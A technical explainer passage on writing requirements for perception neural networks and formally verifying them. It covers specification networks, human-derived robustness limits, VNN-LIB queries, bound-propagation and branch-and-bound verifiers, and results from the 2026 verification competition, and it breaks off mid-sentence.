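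Labels contain errors. Mozumder and colleagues looked at ten portraits that people had labelled as showing glasses and wavy hair but that their classifiers had rejected. Four did not show wavy hair and one did not show glasses. A wrong "yes" includes images the requirement does not cover and causes false alarms, while a wrong "no" excludes relevant images and can hide failures. Errors also accumulate when a requirement combines several terms. Their single-term classifiers had an average accuracy of 94.5%, and if errors were independent, three such classifiers would all be right on only about 84% of images. Distances are especially difficult to label, since even people struggle to tell 9.5 metres from 10.5. If the labels can be off by a metre, a team can lower a 10-metre limit to 9 metres so that every violation it finds is genuine.

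Glossary terms sort images that already have labels. This is enough for testing, including with generated images, but a proof about unseen images needs a precondition that a verifier can evaluate on any input.

### A second network as the precondition

A neural network can serve as this precondition, because a verifier can translate it into arithmetic in the same way as the component. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, call it a specification network. If g recognises a vehicle within 10 metres in the same lane, and f(x) is the acceleration command, the requirement becomes

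for all x: if g(x) = yes, then f(x) ≤ 0

The verifier combines the formulas for both networks and searches for an image that g accepts and for which f outputs a command to accelerate. Xie and colleagues built it on Marabou, an existing verifier, without substantially changing Marabou's core.

Their networks were tiny. For traffic signs, the images were 16 by 16 numbers, the classifier had three hidden layers of 12 units, and the specification networks had three layers of 5 units. They proved for each of ten signs that the classifier names the sign whenever the specification network recognises it. For handwritten digits, the same property failed in every case but one, which ran out of time. A commentary by appliedAI points out that the formula grows with the networks, which limits the method to small ones, and that training and verifying the specification network is itself a challenge.

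The proof covers only what g recognises. If g fails to detect a white van in fog, the requirement does not apply to that image, and f may accelerate without violating it. If g detects a vehicle where there is none, the verifier may return a meaningless counterexample. Xie and colleagues recommend training g on different data from f, and preferably with a different architecture, so that the two networks are less likely to make the same mistakes.

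A verifier that searches all pixel arrays will also find noise that g accepts. Xie and colleagues exclude this noise with an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input. It reproduces images well if they resemble its training images and badly otherwise, so they add the condition that the reproduction differs from the image by at most ε. The counterexamples then looked like digits, whereas without this condition they were often random noise. The condition can also exclude real but rare scenes that the autoencoder reproduces badly, such as an overturned lorry.

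Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, avoid analysing the whole image. They attach the helper, which they call an input property characterizer, to a layer near the component's output:

1. Label training images according to whether they show the concept.
2. Train the characterizer h to reproduce these labels from the values in the chosen layer.
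3. Record the smallest and largest value of each unit in that layer over the training images, and if necessary of the difference between neighbouring units. These ranges define a set S.
4. Prove that no values in S make h answer yes while the remaining layers produce a forbidden output.
5. In operation, raise a warning whenever the layer's values leave S, because the proof does not apply there.

They applied the method to an Audi network that computes where a car should drive next, using data from a stretch of the German A9 motorway. Under the assumptions, they proved that the network never suggests steering far left when the road bends right, but they could not prove that it never suggests driving straight on in such a bend.

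The proof assumes that h is always right. Cheng and colleagues relax this assumption by defining γ as the probability that an image shows the concept but h fails to detect it. They claim the guarantee only with probability 1 − γ, provided that the training images are safe. That figure can mislead if the concept is rare. If 50 of 1,000 images show a vehicle within 10 metres and h misses 5 of them, γ is 0.5% and the guarantee appears to hold for 99.5% of images, but it leaves out 10% of the images with a vehicle that close.

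The missed images may also be the most dangerous ones. If the early layers fail to detect a dark car at night, the later layers contain much the same values as for an empty road. The characterizer then outputs "no", and the proof leaves out an image on which the component is likely to accelerate. Cheng and colleagues encountered a related problem with vehicles in adjacent lanes, where the characterizer did little better than chance. They attribute this to networks' tendency to discard information in their late layers that the output does not need.

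Training a helper for every concept takes labelled images. *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues, 2024) instead uses CLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures that represents images and text as vectors in the same space. The closer an image's vector is to a phrase's vector, the better the phrase fits the image. A learned map between a classifier's internal values and CLIP's vectors lets a verifier check statements about concepts named in words. Mangal and colleagues demonstrated this on an image classifier for ten kinds of object. The helper can now introduce errors in two ways, because CLIP can be wrong about the concept and the map can distort the classifier's values. Captions also rarely state distances, so this approach probably suits "a lorry" better than "within 10 metres".

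### Requirements drawn from human vision

Hu and colleagues write requirements without defining the content of an image. They start from images for which they know the correct answer, or at least the component's original answer, then alter the images and require the component to handle any change that people can handle.

Relevant image changes were identified using CV-HAZOP, a checklist of computer vision hazards with 1,470 entries, of which 954 were kept. Of 50 image transformations in two software collections, 31 matched an entry and could vary continuously. Eight of these were selected to represent different entries.

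A transformation's settings are a poor measure of difficulty, because brightening helps a dark image and harms a bright one. Hu and colleagues therefore define the visual change Δᵥ between an original image x and its altered version x′ using two existing measures of image quality. VSNR is infinite if people cannot see the change. VIF is 1 if the altered image matches the original in quality, lower if it is degraded and higher if it is improved.

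Δᵥ(x, x′) = 0 if VSNR is infinite or VIF is above 1, and 1 − VIF(x, x′) otherwise

The correctness-preservation requirement is

m(f, altered images with Δᵥ ≤ t_c) ≥ m(f, original images)

where m is a measure of performance, such as the share of correct labels. The prediction-preservation requirement needs no correct labels, only a comparison of the answers before and after the change:

s(f, pairs with Δᵥ ≤ t_p) ≥ s(f, pairs with Δᵥ ≤ ε)

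Here s is the share of pairs for which the label stays the same. The right-hand side uses pairs with very small changes because comparing an image with itself would always give 100%. In a small example with changes in brightness, one of three original images and two of six altered ones had correct labels, so the component preserved correctness. But the label changed in one of the six pairs and in none of the three pairs with the smallest changes, so the component failed prediction preservation.

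Hu and colleagues based the limits t_c and t_p on judgments by about 2,000 people recruited online, who saw each image for 0.2 seconds and decided whether it showed a car. For each transformation, five people judged each of 1,000 altered images. This gave 40,000 answers across all transformations, and the researchers collected another 40,000 for the original images. They then sorted the pairs of original and altered images by Δᵥ and set each limit where human performance began to fall by a statistically significant amount.

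| Transformation (ImageNet photographs) | t_c | t_p |
|---|---|---|
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| RGB shift | 0.82 | 0.67 |

For frost, accuracy must not fall for changes up to 0.84, and the share of unchanged labels must not fall for changes up to 0.91. These limits apply only to one task and one kind of image. With the much smaller CIFAR-10 images, both frost limits were 0.61. A team would need a new experiment to find out how much frost people tolerate when judging whether a vehicle is within 10 metres.

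To check a component, Hu and colleagues draw 200 batches of 50 images and estimate the drop in performance and its standard deviation. The component passes if the drop plus 1.645 standard deviations is at most zero. With Gaussian noise, the accuracy of ResNet50, a common image classifier, dropped by 0.0045, with a standard deviation of 0.0061. The drop plus 1.645 standard deviations is about 0.0145, so ResNet50 failed.

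None of the 13 models tested met the requirements with 95% confidence. But the test is stricter for models than for people. The human limit allows any drop in accuracy too small to be statistically significant, whereas the test of a model requires significant evidence that there is no drop. A model whose accuracy did not change would fail about 95% of the time. The measured drops are more informative than the pass or fail results. Accuracy fell in every comparison, by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for the ImageNet models and by 0.8 to 8 points for the CIFAR-10 models. On prediction preservation, several ImageNet models did slightly better than the target, but not by enough to pass. A team could instead set a tolerable drop in advance, such as half a percentage point, and require the upper confidence limit on the drop to stay below it.

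### Boxes, pixels and numbers

An object detector returns a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence score, so a requirement has to define when a box counts as having found an object. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area the predicted and true boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. Suppose the true box is 100 pixels wide and 50 high. A predicted box of the same size but 10 pixels too far right has an IoU of 4,500 / 5,500, or 0.82. If it is also 10 pixels too low, the IoU drops to 3,600 / 6,400, or 0.56. Both predictions count at a threshold of 0.5, but only the first counts at 0.7.

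The IoU threshold should follow from how the system uses the box. Suppose the system computes distance from the height of the box, which is inversely proportional to distance. In the braking example, the estimate at a true distance of 23.25 metres must be at most 30 metres, so the predicted box needs at least 23.25 / 30 = 77.5% of the true height. The IoU cannot exceed the ratio of predicted to true height, so a threshold of 0.775 is sufficient. The common threshold of 0.5 would allow a box of half the true height, giving an estimate of 46.5 metres.

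An overlap threshold alone does not limit missed or false objects. For the driving rule, every vehicle within 10 metres in the same lane should have its own matching box with the class "vehicle" and enough confidence. Requiring separate boxes prevents one large box from counting for two cars. A detector that covered the image with boxes of every size would still pass, so the requirement also needs a limit on unmatched boxes, at least in the lane ahead, where they cause needless braking.

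Verifiers can handle the overlap condition. In *Verification for Object Detection*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024) tried to prove it for a network that finds runways during a landing approach. *COMMIT* (2024) gives a lower bound on the IoU of three-dimensional boxes from bounds on their coordinates.

Other requirements concern several frames. *PerceMon* (2021) presents a tool for monitoring requirements written in a logic that can refer to an object's identity, class, confidence and bounding box at different times. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) introduces a similar logic for regions in two and three dimensions. For example, a team could require that a vehicle detected within 10 metres is detected again in the next frame unless its box was at the edge of the image. The team can check this without ground-truth boxes, but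 a detector that never detects the vehicle also passes.

A segmentation network assigns a class to every pixel. Overall pixel accuracy is a poor requirement because small objects hardly affect it. In an image of 900 by 256 pixels, a pedestrian of 20 by 50 pixels takes up 0.43% of the area, so a network that labels the pedestrian as road can be 99.6% accurate. The IoU of the class "pedestrian", which compares predicted with true pedestrian pixels, would be 0. A requirement can also be limited to the region that matters, for instance by allowing at most a stated number of vehicle pixels in the lane ahead to be labeled "road".

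For a network that returns a number, the postcondition is an error bound. The bound may be one-sided and may depend on the true value, as with the limit of 6.75 metres on overestimates. An average error is unsuitable. If 99 estimates are exact and one is 20 metres too long, the average error is only 0.2 metres.

### Writing the search for a counterexample

Verifiers read requirements in VNN-LIB, a text format that accompanies a network stored in the ONNX format. Ladner and colleagues explain that a VNN-LIB file describes a counterexample to the requirement. The file contains the precondition and the negated postcondition. If the verifier finds values that meet all these conditions, the query is satisfiable and the component violates the requirement. If the verifier proves that no such values exist, the query is unsatisfiable and the component meets the requirement.

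The following query applies this to the driving rule, with a toy image of two numbers. The network `driver` returns an acceleration A, and the specification network `detector` returns a score V for a vehicle within 10 metres in the same lane.

```
(declare-network driver
  (declare-input X real [1,2])
  (declare-output A real [1,1]))
(declare-network detector
  (declare-input W real [1,2])
  (declare-output V real [1,1]))

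(assert (== X[0,0] W[0,0]))
(assert (== X[0,1] W[0,1]))
(assert (>= X[0,0] 0.0))
(assert (<= X[0,0] 1.0))
(assert (>= X[0,1] 0.0))
(assert (<= X[0,1] 1.0))
(assert (>= V[0,0] 0.5))
(assert (> A[0,0] 0.0))
```

The first line of a complete file states the format's version. The first two assertions give both networks the same image, and the next four keep its values between 0 and 1. The last two require the detector to recognise a vehicle and the driver to accelerate anyway. For the camera images of Mozumder and colleagues, the same query would need 691,200 equalities.

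Negating the postcondition is a common source of mistakes. If the postcondition requires the correct class to have the highest score, an image is a counterexample if any other class scores at least as high, so the query must join these comparisons with "or". Joining them with "and" limits the search to images on which every other class scores at least as high as the correct one. The verifier may find none and return "proved" for a network that misclassifies many images.

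Version 1.0 had no precise grammar, so different verifiers accepted different variants. It also allowed only one network with one input and one output. Teams got around this by merging networks into a single file, which meant that they verified a different file from the ones they deployed. The developers announced version 2.0 in December 2025 on Google Groups' *vnn-list*. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, describe its foundations:

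- A query can involve several networks, each with several inputs and outputs. It can also state that two declarations refer to the same network, or to networks with the same structure but different weights, which lets a verifier reuse its calculations.
- A query can constrain values inside a network. A team can use this to write Cheng and colleagues' ranges for a late layer directly.
- Every variable has a type, such as 32-bit floating point. The type `real` in the example explicitly allows the verifier to calculate with exact real numbers, although the deployed network rounds.
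- A formal semantics defines which mathematical question a query poses. Roy and colleagues wrote the definitions in Agda, a proof assistant that checks their consistency.

The new format was adopted quickly. Ladner and colleagues report that every benchmark in the main track of the 2026 competition had a version in this format, and that the verifiers could handle most of them.

They also tightened the rules for counterexamples. Earlier competitions accepted inputs that missed the precondition by a small tolerance, so one verifier could correctly prove a property while another received credit for a counterexample just outside its precondition. Inputs now have to meet the precondition exactly. If only the output misses its condition, by at most 0.0001, the verifier still earns points, but the counterexample does not refute another verifier's proof. A small margin in the requirement for a real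 component avoids such disputes. If the driving rule forbids only accelerations above 0.01 m/s², rounding in the seventh decimal place will not affect whether a car that holds its speed has broken the rule.

### Testing the specification

A verifier can return "proved" because the specification is wrong. In the best-known case, nothing meets the precondition, so the requirement is vacuously true. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) identifies this "antecedent failure" as the problem that first drew serious attention to vacuity. It would happen in the query above if the detector's score never reached 0.5. To check for it, a team removes the last assertion and reruns the query, and the verifier should then find an image that meets the precondition. The team should look at that image, since it may be noise, and confirm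 that the detector accepts several real photographs of a vehicle within 10 metres.

An equivalent check replaces the postcondition with one that is always false. If the verifier still returns "proved", the precondition never holds. *LASA* (2025), on chip security, quotes the theorem behind this check, which states that part of a formula has no effect if setting that part to true or to false makes no difference to whether the system satisfies the formula. *KaPilot* (2026), in which a language model writes specifications for Rust programs, includes a vacuity check because a precondition of "false" passes verification.

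Next, a team should test the specification on outputs it already knows to be correct or incorrect. For an image with a vehicle 8 metres ahead, the specification should reject an acceleration of 1 m/s² and accept one of −2 m/s². For a detector, useful incorrect outputs to test are an empty list, one box that covers the whole image, and a correct box with the wrong class. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), which evaluates specifications that language models write for programming problems, describes errors that such tests can expose. One model had to specify that two numbers share no common factor, but its specification required only that they were not both even. The specification therefore accepted 3 and 6, which are both divisible by 3, and a verifier could have certified a faulty program. Another specification was so complicated that it rejected correct solutions.

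Finally, two requirements contradict each other if some scene meets both preconditions but no output meets both postconditions. If the requirements are written in glossary terms, a program can search for such scenes without any images by trying combinations of true and false for those terms. The program must also be given basic facts, such as that a light cannot be red and green at once.

One of the driving requirements in Mozumder and colleagues' work is that the car must accelerate when the light is green and no vehicle is within 10 metres ahead in the same lane. Without the condition about the vehicle, this requirement would conflict with the 10-metre rule whenever a car ahead was still waiting at a light that had just turned green. Every possible network would then fail, because the acceleration would have to be both above 0 and at most 0.

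Another pair of requirements from the same set is consistent but impractical. In the rightmost lane, the component shall not steer to the right, and in the leftmost lane it shall not steer to the left, except at intersections. On a road with a single lane in the car's direction, that lane is both the rightmost and the leftmost, so the only steering command permitted outside intersections is zero. A network can satisfy both requirements, but the car would then drive off the road at a bend. A better postcondition would limit how far the car may move towards the edge of its lane, which would allow it to follow the curve.

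## Proving that small pixel changes do not alter the output

Once a team has a consistent set of requirements, a verifier can try to prove them. For image networks the requirement is usually local robustness within a norm ball. Take a classifier N that gives class i the score Nᵢ(x), and a reference image x₀ that it assigns to class k. With the maximum-change norm, *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* gives a property equivalent to

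for all x: if ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε, then Nₖ(x) − Nᵢ(x) > 0 for every other class i

The margin is the smallest of these differences. For the distance network, it would be 15 metres minus the estimate. In both cases, the verifier has to show that the margin stays positive for every input in a box.

Each proof covers only one ball. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025) explain in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* that designers want a result for all relevant images but usually settle for a ball around each test image. These balls leave most of the space between images uncovered. In MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, even the two most similar test images differ by 0.33 in some pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, so balls of radius 0.1 around the test images never touch.

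### Why exact answers can take so long

Deciding whether a ball contains a counterexample is NP-complete for ReLU networks. This means a proposed counterexample is quick to check, but a method that always found one quickly could also be used to quickly solve thousands of other problems with no known fast solution.

Once the sign of every ReLU input is fixed, the network is a linear function on the part of the ball where those signs occur. Linear programming, a standard technique, can then quickly determine whether that part contains a counterexample.

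The hardness follows from 3-SAT, a well-known NP-complete puzzle. It asks whether some choice of true and false for a set of variables satisfies a list of clauses such as "a or b or not d". Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark, SAT ReLU, that turns these puzzles into networks. Each network has one input between 0 and 1 for every variable, and one hidden layer with a unit for every clause and two units for every variable. The following units would do the job:

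- ReLU(d − a − b) is 1 if a and b are 0 and d is 1, which is the only combination that breaks the clause. It is 0 for every other combination of zeros and ones. The output y₁ is 1 minus the sum of all clause units.
- ReLU(a) − ReLU(2a − 1) is 0 if a is 0 or 1, and positive in between. The output y₂ is the sum of these differences over all variables.

A classifier can give one class the constant score 1 and another the score y₁ − y₂. Since y₁ is at most 1 and y₂ is at least 0, the two classes can tie only if every clause holds and every variable is 0 or 1. The classifier is therefore robust on the whole input cube exactly when the puzzle has no solution. The cube is a maximum-change ball with radius 0.5 around the point where every input is 0.5, so a verifier that was always fast and exact would solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen credit the hardness result to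 Katz and colleagues, who published it in 2017.

NP-completeness describes the worst case. In the 2026 competition, four verifiers solved all 100 SAT ReLU instances, which had up to 100 variables. For image networks, the difficulty depends mostly on the number of unstable units, meaning ReLUs whose input can be either positive or negative within the ball. A stable unit is linear throughout the ball and adds no cases to check.

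A network can therefore become harder to verify even though it computes the same function. Suppose a stable unit's input z stays between 1 and 3, so the unit outputs z. The expression ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z) + 2 also equals z, but both of its units are unstable. The Relusplitter benchmark in the competition uses this principle to make existing problems harder.

### One network and three methods

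Let x₁ and x₂ each range from −1 to 1, and let

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), y = 2.5 − h₁ − h₂

The task is to prove that y is always positive. Here y represents the margin, and the input square represents a ball of radius 1 around (0, 0).

Interval bound propagation computes a lower and upper bound for each quantity, layer by layer. Both ReLU inputs lie between −2 and 2, so h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 2, and y ≥ 2.5 − 2 − 2 = −1.5. This bound is too loose to prove the property because it lets h₁ and h₂ both equal 2, although h₁ = 2 requires x₂ = 1 and h₂ = 2 requires x₂ = −1.

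Linear bound propagation keeps the connection to the inputs. For z between −2 and 2, the graph of ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line from (−2, 0) to (2, 2), so ReLU(z) ≤ z/2 + 1. Substituting this for both units gives

y ≥ 2.5 − (x₁ + x₂)/2 − 1 − (x₁ − x₂)/2 − 1 = 0.5 − x₁ ≥ −0.5

The bound improves because x₂ cancels, but it is still negative. For example, at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the line allows each unit to be 1.5, although both are 1.

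Splitting on the signs of the ReLU inputs removes this error. Three cases are enough:

1. If x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, then h₁ = 0 and h₂ ≤ 2, so y ≥ 0.5.
2. If x₁ + x₂ > 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0, then h₂ = 0 and h₁ ≤ 2, so y ≥ 0.5.
3. If both are positive, then y = 2.5 − 2x₁, so y ≥ 0.5.

This proves the property. Two ReLUs have four combinations of signs, but the bound in case 1 is tight enough to cover two of them at once. Large verifiers depend on covering multiple combinations together in this way.

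Repeating the calculation for a ball of radius r shows how much each method can prove:

| Method | Bound on y at radius r | Bound at r = 1 | Proof succeeds for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 2.5 − 4r | −1.5 | r < 0.625 |
| Linear relaxation | 2.5 − 3r | −0.5 | r < 0.833 |
| Splitting | 2.5 − 2r | 0.5 | r < 1.25 |

Splitting gives an exact bound, so counterexamples exist from r = 1.25 upwards. At r = 1 there are none, and the negative bounds from the other two methods are inconclusive.

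### The methods in real verifiers

CROWN, the basic method of linear bound propagation, works backward through a deep network. It starts from the output, replaces each ReLU in the last hidden layer with linear bounds, rewrites the result in terms of the previous layer, and repeats these steps until it reaches the pixels. The bounds for each ReLU depend on the range of its input, so the verifier has to bound the earlier layers first.

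A unit with a positive coefficient needs a line below the ReLU instead of above it. Any line αz with α between 0 and 1 is valid, but the choice of α affects the bound. For example, for ReLU(z) − z/2 + 0.1 with z between −2 and 2, the lower bound is −0.9 when α = 0 or α = 1. When α = 0.5, the terms in z cancel and the bound is 0.1. The extension α-CROWN adjusts all these slopes by gradient ascent to maximize the final lower bound.

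If the bound is still negative, most leading verifiers use branch and bound:

1. Put the original problem in a queue.
2. Take a problem from the queue and compute a lower bound on the margin.
3. If the bound is positive, this problem is finished.
4. Otherwise choose an unstable ReLU and add two problems to the queue, one for each sign of its input.
5. Repeat from step 2. If the queue becomes empty, the property holds. If a problem with all signs fixed still violates the property, the verifier has found a counterexample.

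Graphics processors suit this procedure because they can bound many subproblems in parallel. For images, verifiers usually split on ReLUs, since narrowing the range of one pixel among thousands hardly affects the bound. Splitting the input ranges can work well for networks with few inputs, such as the ACAS Xu networks, which have five.

Choosing which problems to bound also saves time. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* found that, in five small image networks, the bound failed to improve from one split to the next in at most 3.4% of steps. Its tool, BMiner, therefore skips several splits ahead, then searches for the earliest point where the proof succeeds. This reduced the average time by 17% to 30%.

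Each split adds a condition that can tighten the linear bounds. Suppose that in the branch x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 a verifier has derived y ≥ 1 − x₁ − x₂. Over the whole square, the right-hand side can be as low as −1. The term β(x₁ + x₂) with β ≥ 0 is never positive in this branch, so adding it to the right-hand side keeps the inequality valid. With β = 1, the bound becomes y ≥ 1. The method β-CROWN adds one such term for each split and optimises the multipliers β. The verifier α,β-CROWN is named after this method and α-CROWN.

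α,β-CROWN also uses cutting planes, which are extra inequalities that hold for the network but not for its relaxation. In the small network, h₁ + h₂ ≤ x₁ + 1 holds everywhere in the square. Adding it gives y ≥ 1.5 − x₁ ≥ 0.5 and proves the property without a split. The difficulty is in finding useful cuts automatically.

Mixed-integer programming hands the whole case analysis to a general-purpose solver. For a ReLU input between −2 and 2, the conditions are

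h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ 2a, h ≤ z + 2(1 − a), with a equal to 0 or 1

If a = 0, the inequalities force h = 0, and if a = 1, they force h = z. If a can take any value from 0 to 1, adding the last two inequalities gives 2h ≤ z + 2, which is the line from the linear relaxation. The encoding is exact, but solving it is slow for large networks. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen speed it up by verifying several balls together if their central images activate similar units. This reduced the average time for a set of balls from 13 hours to 5 on small networks for digits and for CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 pixel photographs in ten classes.

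NeuralSAT builds on SMT (satisfiability modulo theories), which combines a search over true-or-false choices with a solver for arithmetic. Here, each choice is the sign of a ReLU's input. When a combination of signs cannot lead to a counterexample, NeuralSAT records the signs responsible and avoids that combination in the rest of the search. In the small network, it could record that every counterexample needs x₁ + x₂ > 0.

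Other tools push a whole set of inputs through the network. A zonotope describes a set by a centre plus a sum of vectors, each multiplied by its own number between −1 and 1. Because variables can share these numbers, a zonotope preserves some of the dependence between variables that intervals lose. In the example, one can replace h₁ with (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 0.5 + 0.5e, where e lies between −1 and 1. Treating h₂ the same way, with its own number in place of e, gives y ≥ −0.5, the same bound as the linear relaxation.

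A star set also allows linear conditions on its coefficients, so it can represent each side of a split exactly. NNV, a tool from Vanderbilt University, uses star sets and can construct the complete set of counterexamples. These counterexamples are useful for diagnosis, but the number of star sets can double with every unstable unit.

### Results of the 2026 competition

Ladner and colleagues ran 13 tools on 24 benchmarks in the regular track of VNN-COMP 2026. The benchmarks contained 3,373 instances, each with a network, a property and a time limit. The limit was 100 seconds per image in several vision benchmarks. Teams chose among cloud computers of equal cost, and ten of the tools ran on one with a 24-gigabyte graphics card. Correct answers within the limit earned the same points however long they took.

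For each benchmark, the organisers rescale the points so that the best tool gets 100. A tool can therefore score 100 without solving everything, and the overall score rewards tools that enter many benchmarks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reported the previous year's rankings.

| Tool | Main method | 2026 score (of 2,400) | Place in 2025 |
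|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Linear bounds, branch and bound, cuts | 2,344.0 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | Mixture, including zonotopes and branch and bound | 2,278.6 | – |
| PyRAT | Zonotopes, branch and bound | 1,813.6 | 3 |
| NeuralSAT | SMT-style search | 1,725.5 | 2 |
| NNV | Star sets | 1,149.5 | 5 |
| CORA | Zonotopes | 1,055.5 | 4 |
| Bright | Linear bounds, branch and bound | 1,000.5 | – |
| n2v | Star sets, zonotopes | 984.5 | – |
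| SuperSimple | Attack, then linear bounds without splitting | 665.3 | – |
| ACT | Branch and bound | 650.3 | – |
| nnenum | Star sets | 489.3 | 6 |
| SobolBox | Sampling and optimisation | 450.8 | 7 |
| Agate | Intervals, input splitting | 0 | – |

Vibecheck came second in its first year. A team at Stony Brook University created it in two months using Claude Code, an AI coding agent, and it received no penalties. NeuralSAT dropped to fourth because it received 94 penalties for incorrect answers, including wrong or missing counterexamples. These penalties reduced its score to zero on two benchmarks. If those answers had counted as unsolved, NeuralSAT would have scored about 1,866 and finished ahead of PyRAT.

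The next table shows what α,β-CROWN achieved on the main vision benchmarks. "Falsified" means that it found a valid counterexample.

| Benchmark | Networks | Perturbation | Proved | Falsified | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers | 2 and 3 layers, 32 × 32 images | 1/255 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| YOLO detector | Cut-down YOLOv2, 52 × 52 images | Size not given | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 17 and 19 convolutional layers, 32 × 32 images | Size not given | 127 | 33 | 40 |
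| TinyImageNet | 17 convolutional layers, 64 × 64 images | Size not given | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Challenging Certified Training | 7-layer convolutional networks | 1/255 to 8/255 | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million parameters, 150,528 inputs | From one pixel to all | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Traffic signs | Binarised networks, 30 × 30 to 64 × 64 images | Radii 1 to 15 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CORA | 7 fully connected layers of 250 units | Size not given | 25 | 127 | 28 |
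| MetaRoom | 4 and 6 layers, 32 × 56 images | Pixel ranges from tiny camera movements | 93 | 6 | 1 |

Across the whole regular track, α,β-CROWN proved 1,982 properties and falsified 1,182, leaving 209 of the 3,373 instances unsolved. These nine vision benchmarks account for 206 of the 209, so the overall success rate of 94% is a poor guide to the tool's performance on images.

A parameter count alone does not indicate whether a proof is feasible. VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table, yet α,β-CROWN proved every property. Fifteen proofs took less than half a minute, and the other three took about 18 minutes each. Some of these properties allow only a single pixel to change, which probably leaves nearly all units stable. The transformers have fewer than 80,000 parameters, but their properties allow every pixel to change, and 77 instances remained unsolved.

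The traffic-sign networks restrict most of their weights to +1 or −1. No tool proved any of the 45 properties, not even at the smallest radius. α,β-CROWN still received 100 points for this benchmark because it found the most counterexamples.

### How filtering changes the success rate

Benchmark designers remove easy instances so that the results distinguish between tools. For the transformers, they excluded every image for which an attack with 1,000 random starts of 100 steps each found a counterexample. They also excluded images that a simple CROWN-like method could verify, so the 61.5% success rate of α,β-CROWN applies only to the images that neither method settled.

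A verifier's success rate on images left undecided by attacks and simple bounds can fall even as the share of all test images with a proof rises. Suppose a network classifies 600 of 1,000 test images correctly. An attack breaks 150 of them, and simple bounds prove 350 robust. If a strong verifier proves 60 of the remaining 100 robust, its success rate is 60%, and 41% of all test images have a proof. Now suppose better training lets simple bounds prove 440 robust, leaving only the 10 hardest undecided. If the verifier proves 2 of these, its success rate drops to 20%, but the share of all test images with a proof rises to 44.2%.

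To build the Challenging Certified Training benchmark, its designer first ran α,β-CROWN on all 10,000 test images for each of six networks, allowing up to 1,000 seconds per image. The verifier settled 95% of the 60,000 cases. He then selected 60 instances to vary in difficulty, including 18 that had timed out. In the competition, which allowed less time per instance, α,β-CROWN settled 38 of the 60, or 63%, on the same networks.

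The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks exclude images that basic CROWN can verify but include some with known counterexamples. SuperSimple, which relies on CROWN and α-CROWN, proved none of the 400 properties, at least partly because of this selection. On MalBeWare, a malware classification benchmark, it settled 149 of 150 instances.

Removing counterexamples also makes errors harder to notice. ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer instances, most in little more than a second, while α,β-CROWN proved 123 and Vibecheck 111. Because the attack had removed the images with easily found counterexamples, a program that always answered "proved" would probably have achieved the same result as ACT. The benchmark's designers warn that it may not reveal unsound verifiers. ACT also received ten penalties on other benchmarks. A team should want confirmation from another tool before relying on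 ACT's 77 additional proofs, although none of this shows that they are wrong.

### Transformers and detectors

Transformers are harder to bound than ReLU networks because their attention layers multiply quantities that both depend on the image. If u and v are between 0 and 1, then u + v − 1 is a valid linear lower bound on their product uv. At u = v = 0.5, the bound is 0, while the true product is 0.25. Splitting the range of u reduces this error, but no finite number of splits makes the product linear, whereas a ReLU becomes linear after one split. GenBaB extends α,β-CROWN's branch and bound to functions such as this product.

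The competition's transformers are small even for research models. They have two or three layers with three attention heads each, and they classify 60% to 62% of the original CIFAR-10 test images correctly. The designers also replaced layer normalisation, a standard component of transformers, with batch normalisation, which is a fixed linear function once training ends. The results provide little evidence about the large transformers now common in perception.

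Object detectors are also difficult to verify because their output is large. The YOLO benchmark replaces most of YOLOv2 with a much smaller network. From a 52 by 52 image, this network produces 845 boxes, 5 for each of 169 grid cells. The property requires that, for every permitted change, at least one box still predicts the original object with sufficient confidence. α,β-CROWN proved this for 66 of 72 instances, usually in about two seconds each.

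This property is weaker than the box requirements described earlier because it permits any number of false boxes. It also applies to the network's raw output, before post-processing selects the final boxes. The images are also small, and the windscreen camera images of Mozumder and colleagues have 85 times as many pixels. Ladner and colleagues list another traffic-sign detector benchmark on which four tools settled all 39 instances, but only two input numbers vary in it.

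Two years earlier, Aubard, Antal and colleagues (2024) lacked the computing power to prove robustness for a detector of practical size. In *ROSAR*, they wrote robustness properties for YOLOX, which they used to find walls in sonar images. One property lets each pixel vary by a fraction ε of its own brightness and requires a given box to keep its class and enough confidence. They treated the property as satisfied if an attack found no counterexample within two minutes, so the noise limits they report come from tests rather than proofs. The competition still includes no proof for a full-size detector, because its YOLO network is so heavily reduced.

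### Choosing a verifier

A sensible first step is to run an attack and then compute linear bounds without splitting, which quickly shows whether the network has obvious counterexamples and how many images need a stronger method. SuperSimple does this and settled 1,551 instances in the regular track, about half as many as α,β-CROWN.

For the rest, the choice depends on the network and on what the team wants to learn:

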